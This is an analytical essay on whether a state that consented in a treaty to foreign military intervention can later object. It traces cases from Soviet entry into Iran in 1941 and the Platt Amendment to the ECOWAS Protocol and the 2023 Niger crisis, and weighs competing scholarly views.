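# Whether a State That Consented by Treaty to Foreign Intervention Can Later Object

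## Advance consent and the ban on the use of force

Some treaties allow foreign states, or a regional organization, to intervene on a member's territory if certain events occur. A state that joins such a treaty consents in advance, often decades before any crisis. International lawyers disagree about whether that consent still holds if the government objects when the crisis comes. Some think the state is bound by it until it has left the treaty. Others think a government can always refuse foreign troops, whatever an earlier government signed.

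Iran was in this position in August 1941. In 1921, when it was still known abroad as Persia, it had concluded the *Treaty of Friendship between Persia and the Russian Socialist Federal Soviet Republic* (League of Nations Treaty Series, 1922). Article 6 let Russia send in troops if, for example, a foreign power wanted to use Persian territory as a base against Russia and the Persian government could not stop the threat after one request. On 25 August 1941 the Soviet foreign commissar, Vyacheslav Molotov, handed Iran's ambassador in Moscow a note announcing that Soviet troops were entering Iran under Article 6, temporarily and in self-defence. The American ambassador's message, *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Steinhardt) to the Secretary of State*, relayed a Soviet press report that they had already advanced 40 miles.

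The Iranian ambassador objected in a reply to Molotov, which is preserved in the India Office's *Persia* (1941), a British file on the occupation. He protested against the entry of the troops and an "incorrect interpretation of article 6", and asked Molotov to halt the advance while Iran expelled the foreigners Moscow had complained about. Meanwhile, Iranian soldiers were fighting the advancing troops. Steinhardt reported in a further telegram that the ambassador had written the reply on his own initiative, and that the Soviet authorities had failed to transmit the ambassador's telegram to Tehran. So even in this case, one could ask whether Iran itself had objected or only its ambassador.

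Iran's complaint was partly about whether the treaty's condition for intervention had been met. Its parliament had found Article 6 too vague before ratifying the treaty, and the Soviet envoy had then confirmed in writing that the article covered only preparations for a considerable armed attack by supporters of the fallen tsarist regime or their foreign backers. If the Germans in Iran did not fit that description, Moscow had no consent to rely on, and the case is easy. A case is much harder when the condition has clearly been met and the government still objects.

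Lawyers' terminology varies, so some terms need defining. *Advance consent* is consent that a state gives in a treaty to future intervention, before any particular crisis arises. The *intervention clause* is the provision that contains it. *Fresh consent*, which lawyers call ad hoc consent, is given at the time for a particular operation. The *territorial state* is the state where the intervention takes place. *Revocation* means taking back consent to intervention by objecting, without leaving the treaty. *Treaty withdrawal* means leaving the treaty under the procedure and notice period set by the treaty or by general treaty law. The difference matters in practice because a government can object within an hour, while notice periods are commonly as long as a year, and the foreign troops may have arrived and left by then.

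### Why consent makes force lawful

The United Nations did not exist in 1941. Since 1945 the starting point has been Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, which bars members from threatening or using force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence, or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. The Charter's two accepted exceptions are self-defence against an armed attack and force authorized by the Security Council. Perisic (2019), in *Intervention by Invitation*, observes that lawyers dispute the scope of these exceptions but not their legality.

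Consent is not on the list, nor is it in the General Assembly's 1970 declaration on friendly relations, which spells out the ban on force in much more detail. In *Intervention and the Problematisation of Consent*, Kritsiotis, Corten and Fox (2023) guess that the drafters thought the point too obvious to write down.

The usual explanation is that force a government wants on its own territory is not force against that state. Perisic traces this idea to an old legal maxim, *volenti non fit injuria* (a willing person suffers no wrong). She also cites James Crawford, who led the UN's work on the law of state responsibility and treated consent as part of the rule itself. On that reading, consensual force never breaches Article 2(4), so it needs no exception. A rival reading treats consent as a defence that excuses an otherwise unlawful act. Both readings lead to the same result for an ordinary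 request for help.

The leading judicial statement is in paragraph 246 of the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*, which describes intervention as "already allowable at the request of the government of a State". The United States had been backing rebels against Nicaragua's government, and the Court was explaining why an opposition movement cannot validly request intervention. Nolte (2011), in *Intervention by Invitation*, calls the passage authoritative, and the International Law Association's interim report *Use of Force* (2022) treats the basic proposition as uncontested. Whether a state has consented still matters in current disputes. A UN Special Rapporteur (2026) told the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights that American threats of force against drug cartels in Mexico and Colombia, without those states' consent, violate Article 2(4).

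But the Court was writing about a government that asks for help, and did not consider one that had signed a treaty clause allowing intervention years before and now wanted the troops to stay away. The International Law Association repeats an earlier committee's complaint that the Court's remarks on consent are "deceptive in their brevity". Among other questions, those remarks leave open the consequences of withdrawing consent.

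Consent must also be valid. The International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law, requires it to be freely given and clearly established, and the person giving it must have authority to speak for the state. One traditional test of that authority is *effective control*, a government's actual control over the state's territory and institutions. Nolte writes that a government needs at least minimal effective control to invite foreign troops, although one that won free and fair elections can arguably still invite them after losing almost all control.

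Fresh consent has often failed these tests. The Soviet Union justified its 1956 intervention in Hungary by a request from János Kádár, who came to power after the intervention had begun. In Afghanistan in 1979, the invitation came from a leader Moscow had installed after his predecessor was killed. A clause in a published treaty removes most of the doubt about who agreed and when, but it cannot show that the state still agrees. By the time anyone invokes the clause, the government, and perhaps the whole political system, may have changed.

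Besides the ban on force, the customary rule of non-intervention forbids a state to coerce another in matters that the other may decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy. This rule also covers pressure short of armed force, so an operation without soldiers can breach it. A military operation can breach both rules. In 2005 the International Court of Justice found that Uganda's campaign in the Democratic Republic of the Congo had done so. Valid consent prevents both breaches, because doing what a state wants does not coerce it.

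### The promise and its limits

The argument for holding a state to an intervention clause begins with *pacta sunt servanda*, the rule that states must keep their treaties. Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that codifies treaty law, provides that a treaty in force binds its parties and that they must perform it in good faith. A change of government does not release them. If a state could escape an obligation by objecting when it fell due, treaties would be worth little. This is perhaps most true of intervention clauses, because the government whose conduct triggers such a clause is usually the one with the most reason to object.

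That rule has limits. A *peremptory norm* (*jus cogens*) is a rule of international law that states cannot set aside by agreement and that only a later rule of the same rank can change. A treaty that conflicts with one is void. Lawyers generally consider the ban on force peremptory, at least as it applies to aggression, the gravest form of force, but they dispute whether a state can waive it in advance.

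Under Article 103 of the Charter, members' duties under the Charter also prevail over their duties under any other treaty. Michael Reisman, an American international lawyer, pointed out in *Termination of the USSR's Treaty Right of Intervention in Iran* (1980) that this priority depends on rank, not date. It therefore applies to intervention clauses written after 1945 as well as to older ones.

Iran's lawyers had already used Article 103 against the 1921 treaty. In 1948, after an inquiry from the Shah, attorneys for the Iranian embassy in Washington concluded that sending Soviet troops into Iran without its "present free consent" would breach the Charter, whether or not the conditions of Article 6 existed. They said Moscow should go to the Security Council instead, and that Iran could resist in self-defence if Moscow sent troops. George Marshall, the US Secretary of State, wrote in *The Secretary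 of State to the Embassy in Iran* that the State Department "concurs fully".

This is early and unusually direct support for the territorial state, though it comes from Iran's own lawyers and from a government that wanted Soviet troops kept out. The appeal to Article 103 is also partly circular. A treaty clause conflicts with Article 2(4) only if intervention under the clause counts as prohibited force. If the consent given in 1921 is still valid, there is no conflict and Article 103 does not apply.

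### Older clauses and the powers that held them

The United States itself held a right of this kind until 1934. Cuba had consented to American intervention in Article III of a 1903 treaty between the two countries, which President Theodore Roosevelt published in the US State Department's *A Proclamation*. The article allowed intervention for three purposes: to preserve Cuba's independence, to maintain a government "adequate for the protection of life, property, and individual liberty", and to discharge the obligations concerning Cuba that the Treaty of Paris, the peace with Spain, had imposed on the United States. The United States could intervene without a request from Cuba, and the article named no neutral body to decide whether Cuba's government was still adequate.

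Cuba had little choice about it. American troops had stayed after the 1898 war with Spain, and in 1901 Congress authorized the president to hand over the island only once these terms were in the Cuban constitution or an appendix to it. The National Archives' *Platt Amendment (1903)* says the Cubans accepted the terms reluctantly and describes the result as virtually a protectorate. The modern standard requires free consent, so an agreement made during an occupation looks doubtful from the start.

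In May 1912, during a rebellion in eastern Cuba, the United States sent a gunboat and prepared to land forces if Cuba failed to protect American lives and property. President José Miguel Gómez objected, in the US State Department's *The President of Cuba to the President*, that Cuba had not agreed to these measures beforehand and that they put it in a position of "humiliating inferiority". US President William Howard Taft replied in *The President to the President of Cuba* that the ships had nothing to do with intervention. A few days later the US State Department (1912) told its envoy in Havana that it did not undertake to consult Cuba before a temporary landing. It maintained that such landings rested on general international practice and were separate from its treaty rights.

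That makes 1912 a poor precedent for either side. The National Archives lists it, with those of 1906, 1917 and 1920, among the interventions for which the Platt Amendment supplied the terms. But Washington was careful at the time to claim a right that did not depend on Cuba's advance consent, so the two governments never fully argued whether an objection could defeat the clause. The treaty also had no withdrawal procedure, and Cuba was released from it only when the United States agreed to a new *Treaty of Relations* (1934).

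The Iranian clause was just as one-sided, giving Russia a right of entry and Iran none. It came two articles after the two states promised to stay out of each other's internal affairs. Iran repudiated the clause after the revolution of 1979, the event behind Reisman's comment, but the rest of the treaty kept some standing. The preamble to the Iran–Russia *Treaty on the Comprehensive Strategic Partnership* (2025) still lists the 1921 agreement among the legal foundations of the relationship. A state may thus try to end one clause permanently while keeping the rest of the treaty. This goes further than objecting to a single operation but stops short of withdrawing from the treaty.

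France's defence treaties with most of its former African colonies provided for French help with "internal defence" at the request of the African government, so the treaties required fresh consent each time. Nolte records that France used them to legitimize many interventions, including in Gabon in 1964 and 1990 and in Chad several times. Critics called the treaties neo-colonial, and most ended or changed greatly after the Cold War. They help little in deciding whether a government can later object, because the sitting government requested the help.

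### Three modern clauses and three answers

The most important clauses today concern Cyprus and Africa. Article IV of the 1960 Treaty of Guarantee reserves the right of Greece, Turkey and the United Kingdom to take action to restore Cyprus's constitutional order, and Turkey relied on it in 1974. Article 4(h) of the African Union's Constitutive Act gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state over war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. The 1999 Protocol of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) lets the bloc authorize intervention in a member state for reasons including a humanitarian disaster or the overthrow of an elected government.

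The African clauses give the right to intervene to an organization of which the territorial state is a member. Perisic thinks this matters. She denies that a treaty can give another state a blank authorization for force, but she accepts something close to one when the recipient is an international organization, and she cites the African Union alongside the Security Council as an example. The comparison overstates the Union's authority, because coercive action by a regional organization is *enforcement action*, which requires Security Council authorization under Article 53 of the Charter, while the Council can act without another body's permission.

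No court has settled what effect a later objection has on advance consent. In 2011, Nolte found no universal acceptance that giving consent in advance, or to a group of states, changes the ordinary legal standards. The closest thing to a written rule is the Institut de droit international's *Military assistance on request* (2011), a non-binding resolution by an association of jurists. Under Article 4, assistance based on a treaty still requires an ad hoc request for the specific case. Under Article 5, the requesting state may withdraw its consent at any time, even consent given in a treaty. However, the resolution covers only unrest below the level of civil war, and only troops sent to help a government against non-state actors or individuals. It therefore does not cover interventions against the government itself, which the African Union and ECOWAS clauses allow.

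That leaves three possible answers. The table covers cases in which the trigger has occurred, the operation stays within the clause's terms, and the intervening side has neither Security Council authorization nor a claim of self-defence.

| Effect of advance consent | The territorial state agrees | It stays silent | It objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| It binds until the treaty ends | Lawful; fresh consent is unnecessary | Lawful | Still lawful; the state's way out is treaty withdrawal |
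| It holds unless revoked | Lawful | Lawful | Unlawful from the objection onward |
| It never suffices without fresh consent | Lawful, because of the fresh consent | Unlawful | Unlawful |

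## The view that consent in a treaty binds until the treaty ends

In July 2023 soldiers in Niger overthrew the elected president, and ECOWAS threatened to restore him by force. The new rulers objected, but Buchan and Tsagourias (2023) argued in *Intervention by invitation and the scope of state consent* that their objection had no legal effect. Niger had ratified the 1999 Protocol, which allows intervention when an elected government is overthrown, and in their view it remained bound until it left ECOWAS. Konchak, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, reached the same conclusion in *An Option for ECOWAS?*. Hathaway, Brower and colleagues (2013) had defended treaty clauses allowing intervention against mass atrocities on similar grounds in *Consent-Based Humanitarian Intervention*.

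Buchan and Tsagourias start from the reading that force used with a state's consent falls outside Article 2(4). They see no reason why it should matter whether the state consented last week or in 1999, since the conduct is the same: military action on its territory. If the older consent is still valid, the operation is lawful from the outset. They also deny that the ban on force is peremptory, but this argument does not depend on that.

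The obvious difference between the two cases is that a state that agreed last week probably still agrees. Most of the arguments below are meant to show that this difference has no legal weight.

### The state's consent and the government's

A government signs a treaty on behalf of the state, which is the party to it. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that consent, once given, no longer depends on the government that gave it. A government that dislikes a clause can enter a reservation when joining, if the treaty permits one, or it can seek an amendment or leave the treaty. It cannot stay in the treaty and drop one provision, because consent covers the treaty as a whole.

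This argument works well against a government that claims not to be bound by its predecessors' commitments, but less well against the claim that the state itself may change its mind. If a signature in 1999 counted as the state's act, an objection by today's government presumably does too, so the state has both consented and objected. *Intervention and Consent* (Lieblich 2011) cites two lawyers who would follow the later decision. David Wippman thinks the state's will at the moment of intervention should prevail over its will when it made the treaty. Yoram Dinstein holds that a government can withdraw consent to intervention even when doing so breaches the agreement.

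Under Dinstein's position, an objecting government may be breaking its promise, but the troops may still have no right to enter. Similarly, a patient who refuses a booked operation on the day may owe the clinic money, but the surgeon cannot go ahead. *Pacta sunt servanda* may therefore show only that the objection is wrongful, while Buchan and Tsagourias's argument requires it to be ineffective. They draw some support from the International Court of Justice's 2005 judgment on Uganda's campaign in the Congo, which they read as implying that a state must withdraw formal consent formally.

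Hathaway and colleagues give an answer that is probably better. UN members agreed in the Charter that the Security Council may authorize force on their territory, and a member cannot stop such an operation by revoking its consent to the Charter the night before. The Council's power rests on a treaty, so in at least this case a later objection does not defeat advance consent to force, and the comparison with the patient fails.

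The Charter is a difficult comparison because it contains both the ban on force and the Council's power, and it prevails over other treaties. Hathaway and colleagues accept that a regional treaty is not its equivalent, though they think the principle is the same. Buchan and Tsagourias regard attempts to set the Council apart as unconvincing or circular. The Charter does establish that states can bind themselves in advance to accept force, but it cannot settle the disputed question of whether a smaller group of states can do so by a treaty of their own.

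### Sovereignty and the *Wimbledon* judgment

The *Wimbledon* case is the standard answer to the common objection that an intervention clause gives away too much sovereignty. In 1921 Germany, citing its neutrality in the war between Poland and Soviet Russia, refused to let the steamship *Wimbledon* carry munitions for Poland through the Kiel Canal. The Treaty of Versailles required Germany to keep the canal open to ships of all nations at peace with it. In 1923 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, ruled against Germany. It rejected the idea that a state abandons its sovereignty by accepting a treaty obligation, because "the right of entering into international engagements is an attribute of State sovereignty".

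Buchan and Tsagourias apply this to ECOWAS. They argue that a state uses its sovereignty when it joins an organization with power to intervene, and that no member is subordinate to another because the same clause applies to all of them. The Cuban and Iranian clauses differed in that they bound only the weaker party. Konchak also thinks such clauses are lawful because of the basic qualities of sovereignty.

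Hathaway and colleagues go further and call these treaties sovereignty-enhancing. They compare the state to Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast before sailing past the Sirens. A government that fears a future collapse or tyrant can arrange protection for its people now, but the arrangement is worth having only if it still binds the state later. They cite the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik, who found that new democracies have sometimes created human rights institutions to guard against their own backsliding.

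*Wimbledon* gives this view only limited support. The Court held Germany liable for refusing passage and ordered it to pay compensation, but it did not have to decide whether France, whose company had chartered the ship, could have forced its way through the canal. The judgment is therefore consistent with Dinstein's position that a state owes compensation for breaking its treaty commitment but does not have to accept foreign troops.

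The Ulysses comparison has a different weakness. Ulysses bound himself, while a government that signs an intervention clause binds its successors and a population that may never have voted on it. Critics whom Lieblich reports argue that a people cannot subordinate its political future to foreign powers without giving up self-determination, so past consent is no consent at all. As stated, this argument would rule out too much. Lieblich notes that states may even merge and cease to exist, and a clause limited to coups or massacres, in a treaty the state can leave, falls well short of complete subordination. But a merged state has no government left to object, whereas a state that signs an intervention clause continues to exist and to have a will of its own, which is why the problem arises.

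Buchan and Tsagourias also ask where an exception for intervention clauses would stop. If a state may disregard one treaty promise because it touches something important, they see no reason why it could not disregard others, and treaties are often carefully balanced compromises. According to Lieblich, Wippman answers that agreements authorizing force are a special type. They affect the core of a state's independence, and they also concern other states, because a contested intervention can threaten international peace. That distinction seems workable, since a state could object to foreign troops without gaining a right to disregard a tariff schedule.

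### Founding treaties as constitutions

Much of this would apply to any treaty, but Buchan and Tsagourias add an argument that applies only to treaties that found an organization. In their account, such a treaty works like a constitution. It creates a new legal person with its own aims, organs, powers and decision rules, and those rules do not always require unanimity. A member's consent therefore lasts until the organization ends or the member leaves. It also covers later developments in the organization that have not been added to the treaty by formal amendment. They quote a judge's remark from 1948 that an institution, once established, "acquires a life of its own".

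On this view, a member consents to a procedure as well as a result. Under the 1999 Protocol, ECOWAS's Mediation and Security Council, a body of nine member states, can authorize intervention by a two-thirds majority. By joining, Niger accepted that this council, not its own government, would decide whether the conditions for intervention had been met and whether to send troops. Requiring Niger's agreement again at that point would give it a veto over a decision that the Protocol leaves to a majority of the council.

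This is the most distinctive part of their case. It explains why other members may act on their own judgment of the facts, which the plain appeal to *pacta sunt servanda* does not. A vote among neighbours is an improvement on the Iranian case of 1941, when Moscow alone decided that the condition in the 1921 treaty had been met.

How much of an improvement this is depends on the vote. Hathaway and colleagues calculate that four states could be enough, because the council needs only two-thirds of its members present and two-thirds of those present in favour. The list of triggers also ends with any other situation the council may decide on. They call this wording "dangerously broad", even though they support such treaties in general. Consent has to be clearly established, and its limits are hard to identify when the clause lets the recipient extend them. This is a serious problem for the open-ended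 trigger, though not for the overthrow of an elected government, which the Protocol names. Consent that expands as the organization develops makes the problem worse.

The treaty texts also pose a difficulty for this argument. Buchan and Tsagourias acknowledge that the founding treaty of ECOWAS, signed in 1975 and later revised, gives it no right to intervene. The power comes from the 1999 security Protocol, which has its own withdrawal clause. So they have to treat the founding treaty and the Protocol as parts of one constitution. The African Union's intervention clause fits their argument better because it is in that organization's founding treaty.

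National constitutions also usually provide a court that can stop the executive before it acts, which these treaties lack in practice. An outvoted ECOWAS member has no obvious place to take its complaint while the troops are on their way. All it can do immediately is object, and on this view the objection has no legal effect.

### Would a veto make the clause pointless?

The most intuitively forceful argument is that letting a government object would defeat the purpose of these clauses. Their drafters wanted a response to atrocities and coups, and a government that commits atrocities or takes power in a coup is very unlikely to invite foreign troops to stop it. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that if the government's objection counts, the clause is redundant. It would operate only when the government agreed, and that fresh consent would make the intervention lawful without a treaty. Hathaway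 and colleagues agree that an absolute right to revoke would leave such treaties "impotent".

The treaty texts support this view of what the parties intended. The ECOWAS Protocol lists a request from the member state concerned as one way to start an intervention, alongside decisions by ECOWAS organs and requests from the African Union's predecessor or the United Nations. It would be odd to list those other routes if the state always had to agree. Similarly, the African Union's Constitutive Act gives members a right to request intervention in Article 4(j), separate from the Union's own right to intervene in Article 4(h).

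A clause can still be useful even if an objection defeats it. Foreign troops would otherwise need someone's permission to enter, and silence is not permission, but a clause lets the organization act until the state objects. The practical value is small when a government is functioning, since objecting takes a single statement, and coup leaders tend to object early.

An intervention clause matters more when the state has no functioning government. Dinstein's rule that consent can always be withdrawn applies only while the state has a government capable of withdrawing it. If the central authorities have collapsed, nobody can give new consent or revoke the old, so the treaty supplies permission that would otherwise be missing. Liberia came close to this in 1990. When ECOWAS intervened in its civil war, it relied on a request from President Samuel Doe, who had by then effectively lost control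 of the state (Niyo 2025, *More Stick and Less Carrot*). An intervention clause like the one in the later Protocol would have given ECOWAS a firmer legal basis.

A clause also gives the organization authority under its own rules. ECOWAS began as an economic union, and a president's invitation alone could not authorize its organs to raise a force and commit members to an operation. The 1999 Protocol created the decision procedure and provided for standby forces. An organization needs these powers even when the territorial state agrees or the Security Council has authorized the operation.

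Political pressure is a less certain benefit. A government that has accepted the clause will find it harder to present other members' concern as meddling, and if its objection breaches the treaty, they may have grounds for sanctions or suspension. But if objection defeats the clause, the organization can no longer lawfully threaten to invade once the government has objected, which greatly weakens the clause as a deterrent. Buchan and Tsagourias themselves cite the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, under which a threat of force is unlawful whenever using that force would be.

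After a coup, one can also accept that governments may revoke consent but deny that the coup leaders are the government for this purpose. In 2009 the regime that had seized power in Honduras tried to leave the Organization of American States, which was about to suspend the country. A senior official of the organization replied that only legitimate governments could withdraw. Niyo suggests restricting, at least temporarily, a new regime's power to revoke a clause designed to prevent its seizure of power. If lawyers accepted that, an anti-coup clause would still serve most of its purpose without binding every government against its will.

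The same answer does not work when an established government that everyone recognizes commits atrocities. Lieblich singles out withdrawal of consent by such a government as the harder case. By any ordinary test, the government speaks for the state. If it can revoke its consent, the clause gives its victims almost no protection, and outsiders must again seek authorization from the Security Council. Buchan and Tsagourias are largely right about the effect of a veto in this case.

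Even so, while there is good evidence of what the parties wanted the clause to do, their purpose does not show that the law allowed it. If two states agreed to permit torture on each other's territory, their clause would also be useless once a court applied the law to it, and nobody would take that as a reason to uphold the clause. The redundancy argument assumes that consent to force is different from consent to torture, which is a separate question.

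### What practice adds

Konchak draws a different kind of evidence from the conduct of ECOWAS and others. ECOWAS threatened force in Côte d'Ivoire in 2010 and in The Gambia in 2016, after presidents who had lost elections refused to leave office. In 2012 it sent troops to Guinea-Bissau after a coup. The Security Council and other states and organizations endorsed these steps or did not condemn them, and Konchak reads the pattern as tacit acceptance of a treaty right to intervene. *How Africa Shapes International Law* (2024) goes further, treating other states' silence as acquiescence and suggesting that the Council's repeated praise for ECOWAS could prevent the Council from denouncing similar operations later.

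These cases offer little support for a right to override an objection. ECOWAS never carried out its threat in Côte d'Ivoire, and Guinea-Bissau formally accepted the deployment. In The Gambia, the sitting president resisted, but Senegal, acting for ECOWAS, justified the operation by citing an appeal from the president-elect. Konchak himself notes that ECOWAS did not explicitly invoke its treaty in that case, and that several Security Council members supported the resolution on The Gambia only because it did not authorize force.

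In *Some aspects about the legality of treaty-based interventions by regional organisations*, by contrast, Castelar Campos (2020) finds that regional organizations increasingly obtain some form of consent from national authorities before intervening, even when their treaties do not require it, though he thinks it may be too early to call this a legal requirement. Buchan and Tsagourias reply that the organizations may have sought consent for political reasons, and that the African Union's retreat over Burundi in 2016 had explanations other than the government's refusal.

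Because there are so few clear cases, the result depends on which side has the burden of proof. If the treaty text is the starting point, opponents of this view must show that a customary rule overrides the text, and they probably cannot. Starting from the ban on force, supporters need an example of states accepting an intervention over a government's objection solely because a treaty clause allowed it, and none of Konchak's earlier cases is one.

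### Limits and exits

Everyone who holds this view accepts that an intervention clause has limits. Buchan and Tsagourias accept that an operation is lawful only within the bounds of the consent, so an event outside the listed triggers would not justify it. They also hold that if ECOWAS used force without the votes its rules require, it would breach both the treaty and Article 2(4), unless the Security Council had authorized the action. Their argument assumes that the state gave its consent freely, so the validity of Cuba's clause would be doubtful on this view too.

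Proponents' main concession is that a state may leave the treaty. Under the ECOWAS treaty, a state remains bound for a year after giving notice, and Buchan and Tsagourias think an intervention during that year would be lawful, if perhaps unwise. Hathaway and colleagues recommend a one-year delay in all such treaties, to stop a government from withdrawing just as an intervention approaches. Under the Vienna Convention, even a state that claims the treaty is void must notify the other parties and normally wait at least three months for objections.

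In January 2024, the military leaders of Niger, Mali and Burkina Faso announced that they were leaving ECOWAS "with immediate effect" (Svicevic 2024, *Niger, Mali and Burkina Faso's withdrawal from ECOWAS*). On the strict view, they could not leave immediately, and their states remained subject to the intervention clause until January 2025.

Because withdrawal takes a year, the right to leave protects a state against future interventions but rarely against the one it is facing. The Honduran precedent weakens this protection further, because if only a legitimate government can withdraw, a state under military rule may be unable to leave at all. Some treaties, like Cuba's of 1903, have no exit clause.

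### From regional organizations to a single guarantor

Buchan and Tsagourias, like Konchak, make their arguments about regional organizations. It is less clear that the same reasoning would let one state hold another to an intervention clause in a bilateral treaty. The constitutional argument would not apply, since a promise to a single neighbour creates no organs and involves no vote. The other arguments would still apply, because consent to a bilateral treaty also survives a change of government, giving that consent is also an exercise of sovereignty, and a veto would weaken a bilateral clause just as much.

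Hathaway and colleagues think the law certainly allows two states to conclude a treaty of this kind. They prefer regional organizations, though, because they think these know local politics better and have voting rules that make abuse harder. Giorgio Gaja, who led the International Law Commission's work on the responsibility of international organizations, took a stricter view in 2006. Castelar Campos quotes him as saying that general consent allowing another state to intervene on its own initiative would conflict with a peremptory norm. Gaja thought a different view was possible for a regional organization whose power to use force is part of its members' political integration.

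The distinction has some basis in history. Castelar Campos recalls that the old treaties of guarantee let strong states maintain the order they preferred in weak ones, and he attributes the modern demand for fresh consent to the resulting abuses. Lieblich describes a bilateral agreement from 1997 that gave Nigeria a right to use force to help Sierra Leone against "internal or external threats". That agreement did not test whether a state can later object, because Sierra Leone's president asked for help the day after a coup drove him out.

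Gaja's distinction is sensible as policy, but it is a problem for the view that consent alone makes the force lawful. On that view, it should not matter who receives the consent. If it does matter, then the collective decision must be part of what justifies an ECOWAS intervention, along with the consent given in 1999.

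## The views that a later objection prevails

Other lawyers think that a government can keep foreign troops out by refusing them, even while the treaty containing the intervention clause is in force. They disagree about whether the clause is enough when the state says nothing. In a 2023 German book, Svenja Raube treats the clause as a sufficient legal basis until the state revokes its consent. Erika de Wet of the University of Graz and Olivier Corten of the Université libre de Bruxelles think the clause is never sufficient, so the state must consent again when the crisis comes.

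A state may say nothing for several reasons. Its government may have collapsed, or mutinous soldiers may be holding its president. A cabinet may also want to avoid the political damage of either inviting its neighbours' troops or turning them away.

### Consent until the state takes it back

Raube starts from a position close to that of Buchan and Tsagourias. According to Kiel (2024), reviewing *Die antizipierte Einladung zur militärischen Gewaltanwendung im Völkerrecht*, she surveys state practice at length and finds no basic difference between advance and fresh consent. A treaty clause can take an operation outside the ban on force even if it is years old and worded generally. But Raube thinks this puts the state's freedom of decision at risk, so she adds a right to revoke consent at any time, even implicitly, without following the treaty's withdrawal procedure.

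Raube gives two main reasons. First, the operation is lawful because of the invitation contained in the treaty, not because of the treaty as a bargain between the parties, so the invitation can lapse while the rest of the treaty stays in force. Second, the ban on force is peremptory, at least in its core. She infers that a state which lifts the ban for its own territory must be free to restore it, whatever the treaty's terms on withdrawal.

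The first reason is weak on its own. A treaty right to fish in a neighbour's waters could also be described as an invitation, yet few lawyers would let the neighbour cancel it immediately. Raube's argument therefore depends mostly on the peremptory character of the ban, but that reason has a problem too. If states cannot set the ban aside by agreement, the clause is presumably void. If they can, it is not obvious why the ordinary rules on leaving a treaty should not apply.

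Her position needs a middle category, a protection that its holder can waive but cannot permanently give up by agreement. National law contains such protections, and Raube draws on the rules about consent in criminal law. Someone who agrees to a medical procedure or a boxing match can normally still call it off, whatever they have signed. It is less clear that the category applies to states, since the government that refuses the troops may not be the one that suffers if they stay away. Kiel worries instead that stressing a state's freedom to lift the ban weakens it at a time when it is already eroding.

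Revocation can be implicit, so Raube's view covers fewer silent states than it first appears to. A government that orders its army to resist, or asks the Security Council to stop the operation, has presumably revoked its consent even if it never mentions the treaty. In Iran in 1941, soldiers' resistance to the Soviet advance might have settled whether the ambassador spoke for his government.

But if the state revokes its consent only after the troops have arrived, everything they did before the revocation was lawful. If the condition in Article 6 had been met in 1941, Raube's approach would apparently make the start of the Soviet advance lawful, while de Wet and Corten would require the Soviet Union to ask for consent before crossing the border. An intervening state could exploit Raube's approach by sending troops in quickly and with little notice, before the other state objects.

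### The demand for fresh consent

De Wet's 2020 article concerns what she calls pro-invasion clauses. According to the University of Graz's summary, she asks whether general international law requires consent to be given close to the time of the military assistance, and she examines the African Union and ECOWAS clauses. She concludes that customary law requires fresh consent, relying largely on how the African organizations have acted.

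Showing that organizations ask for permission is not enough to support that claim. They would ask under Raube's view too, since a government's agreement removes any doubt about revocation. Backing down when the government refuses is also consistent with both views. To tell the views apart, one would need a case in which the state stayed silent, the organization intervened based on the clause alone, and other states condemned it for not asking again. Such a case is hard to find. African practice may therefore be decent evidence that a state's objection counts, but it is much weaker evidence that an organization needs fresh consent when the state is silent.

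Corten bases his position partly on the argument that regional treaties cannot set aside peremptory rules on force. In *La crise du Niger et les perspectives d'intervention militaire* (2023), he also writes that valid consent must be clearly established, actually expressed, and specific rather than general. A week after the coup in Niger, the deposed president, Mohamed Bazoum, appealed in the *Washington Post* to the United States and the wider world to help restore constitutional order. Corten considers this appeal too vague to justify military action because Bazoum did not mention the means. He contrasts it with the 2015 request by Yemen's president, Abdrabbo Mansour Hadi, who explicitly asked Gulf states to intervene militarily.

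The 1999 ECOWAS Protocol only partly meets this standard. It expressly provides for a military force, which Bazoum's appeal did not, but nobody drafting it could have known what a force would face in Niger in 2023, how large it would need to be or how long it would stay. A treaty could settle some of this in advance, for example by capping troop numbers and the length of the operation. The need for specific consent is therefore a good reason to distrust loosely drafted clauses, but it does not show that every clause needs fresh consent.

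The demand for fresh consent causes the most difficulty when a state has no functioning government. No one can then give that consent, so the clause fails when it would be most useful, and only the Security Council can authorize the intervention. A defender can fairly reply that the Charter is supposed to work this way, as long as the Council acts. When it does not, the rule protects the independence of a state that nobody is governing, possibly against the wishes of most of the people living in it.

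### From Doswald-Beck to the Rhodes resolution

Distrust of such clauses long predates de Wet. The International Law Association describes Louise Doswald-Beck's 1985 article on intervention by invitation as perhaps the authoritative work on the subject for decades. Doswald-Beck wanted to rule out most military help for governments facing internal opposition. Gerhard Hafner, the Austrian lawyer who prepared the Institut de droit international's work on the subject, links this to her concern about power. States tended to judge an intervention by their political relations with the governments involved. Hafner (2009) notes in *Present Problems of the Use of Force in International Law* that Nolte later criticized her for examining too few cases.

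The American international lawyer David Wippman added to the theory in *Military Intervention, Regional Organizations, and Host-State Consent* (1996). The International Law Commission had described consent to intervention as a kind of agreement between two states that suspends the rules that normally apply between them. Wippman found it more plausible that lack of consent is part of the definition of the wrong. In his view, the law forbids intervention against the will of the state.

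The choice matters here because an agreement normally lasts until the parties end it, whereas a will can change. But Wippman's definition does not settle whether the will expressed in the treaty or the one expressed today counts. Buchan and Tsagourias share his understanding of consent but choose the will expressed in the treaty, while Wippman chooses the later one. Hafner describes Wippman as strongly in favour of letting a state revoke its consent. That puts him nearer to Raube than to de Wet on the question of a state that stays silent, although lawyers who want fresh consent in every case can use much of his reasoning.

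Hafner's own draft, which the Institut discussed in Naples in September 2009, fell between the two views. Under Article 4, a treaty could supply consent by itself if it referred explicitly to a concrete situation in which the state sought assistance, as Raube thinks any valid treaty clause can. If the treaty dealt only with assistance in general, the state had to consent again in the specific case, as de Wet requires. Article 10 let the state withdraw its consent at any time, even consent given in a treaty.

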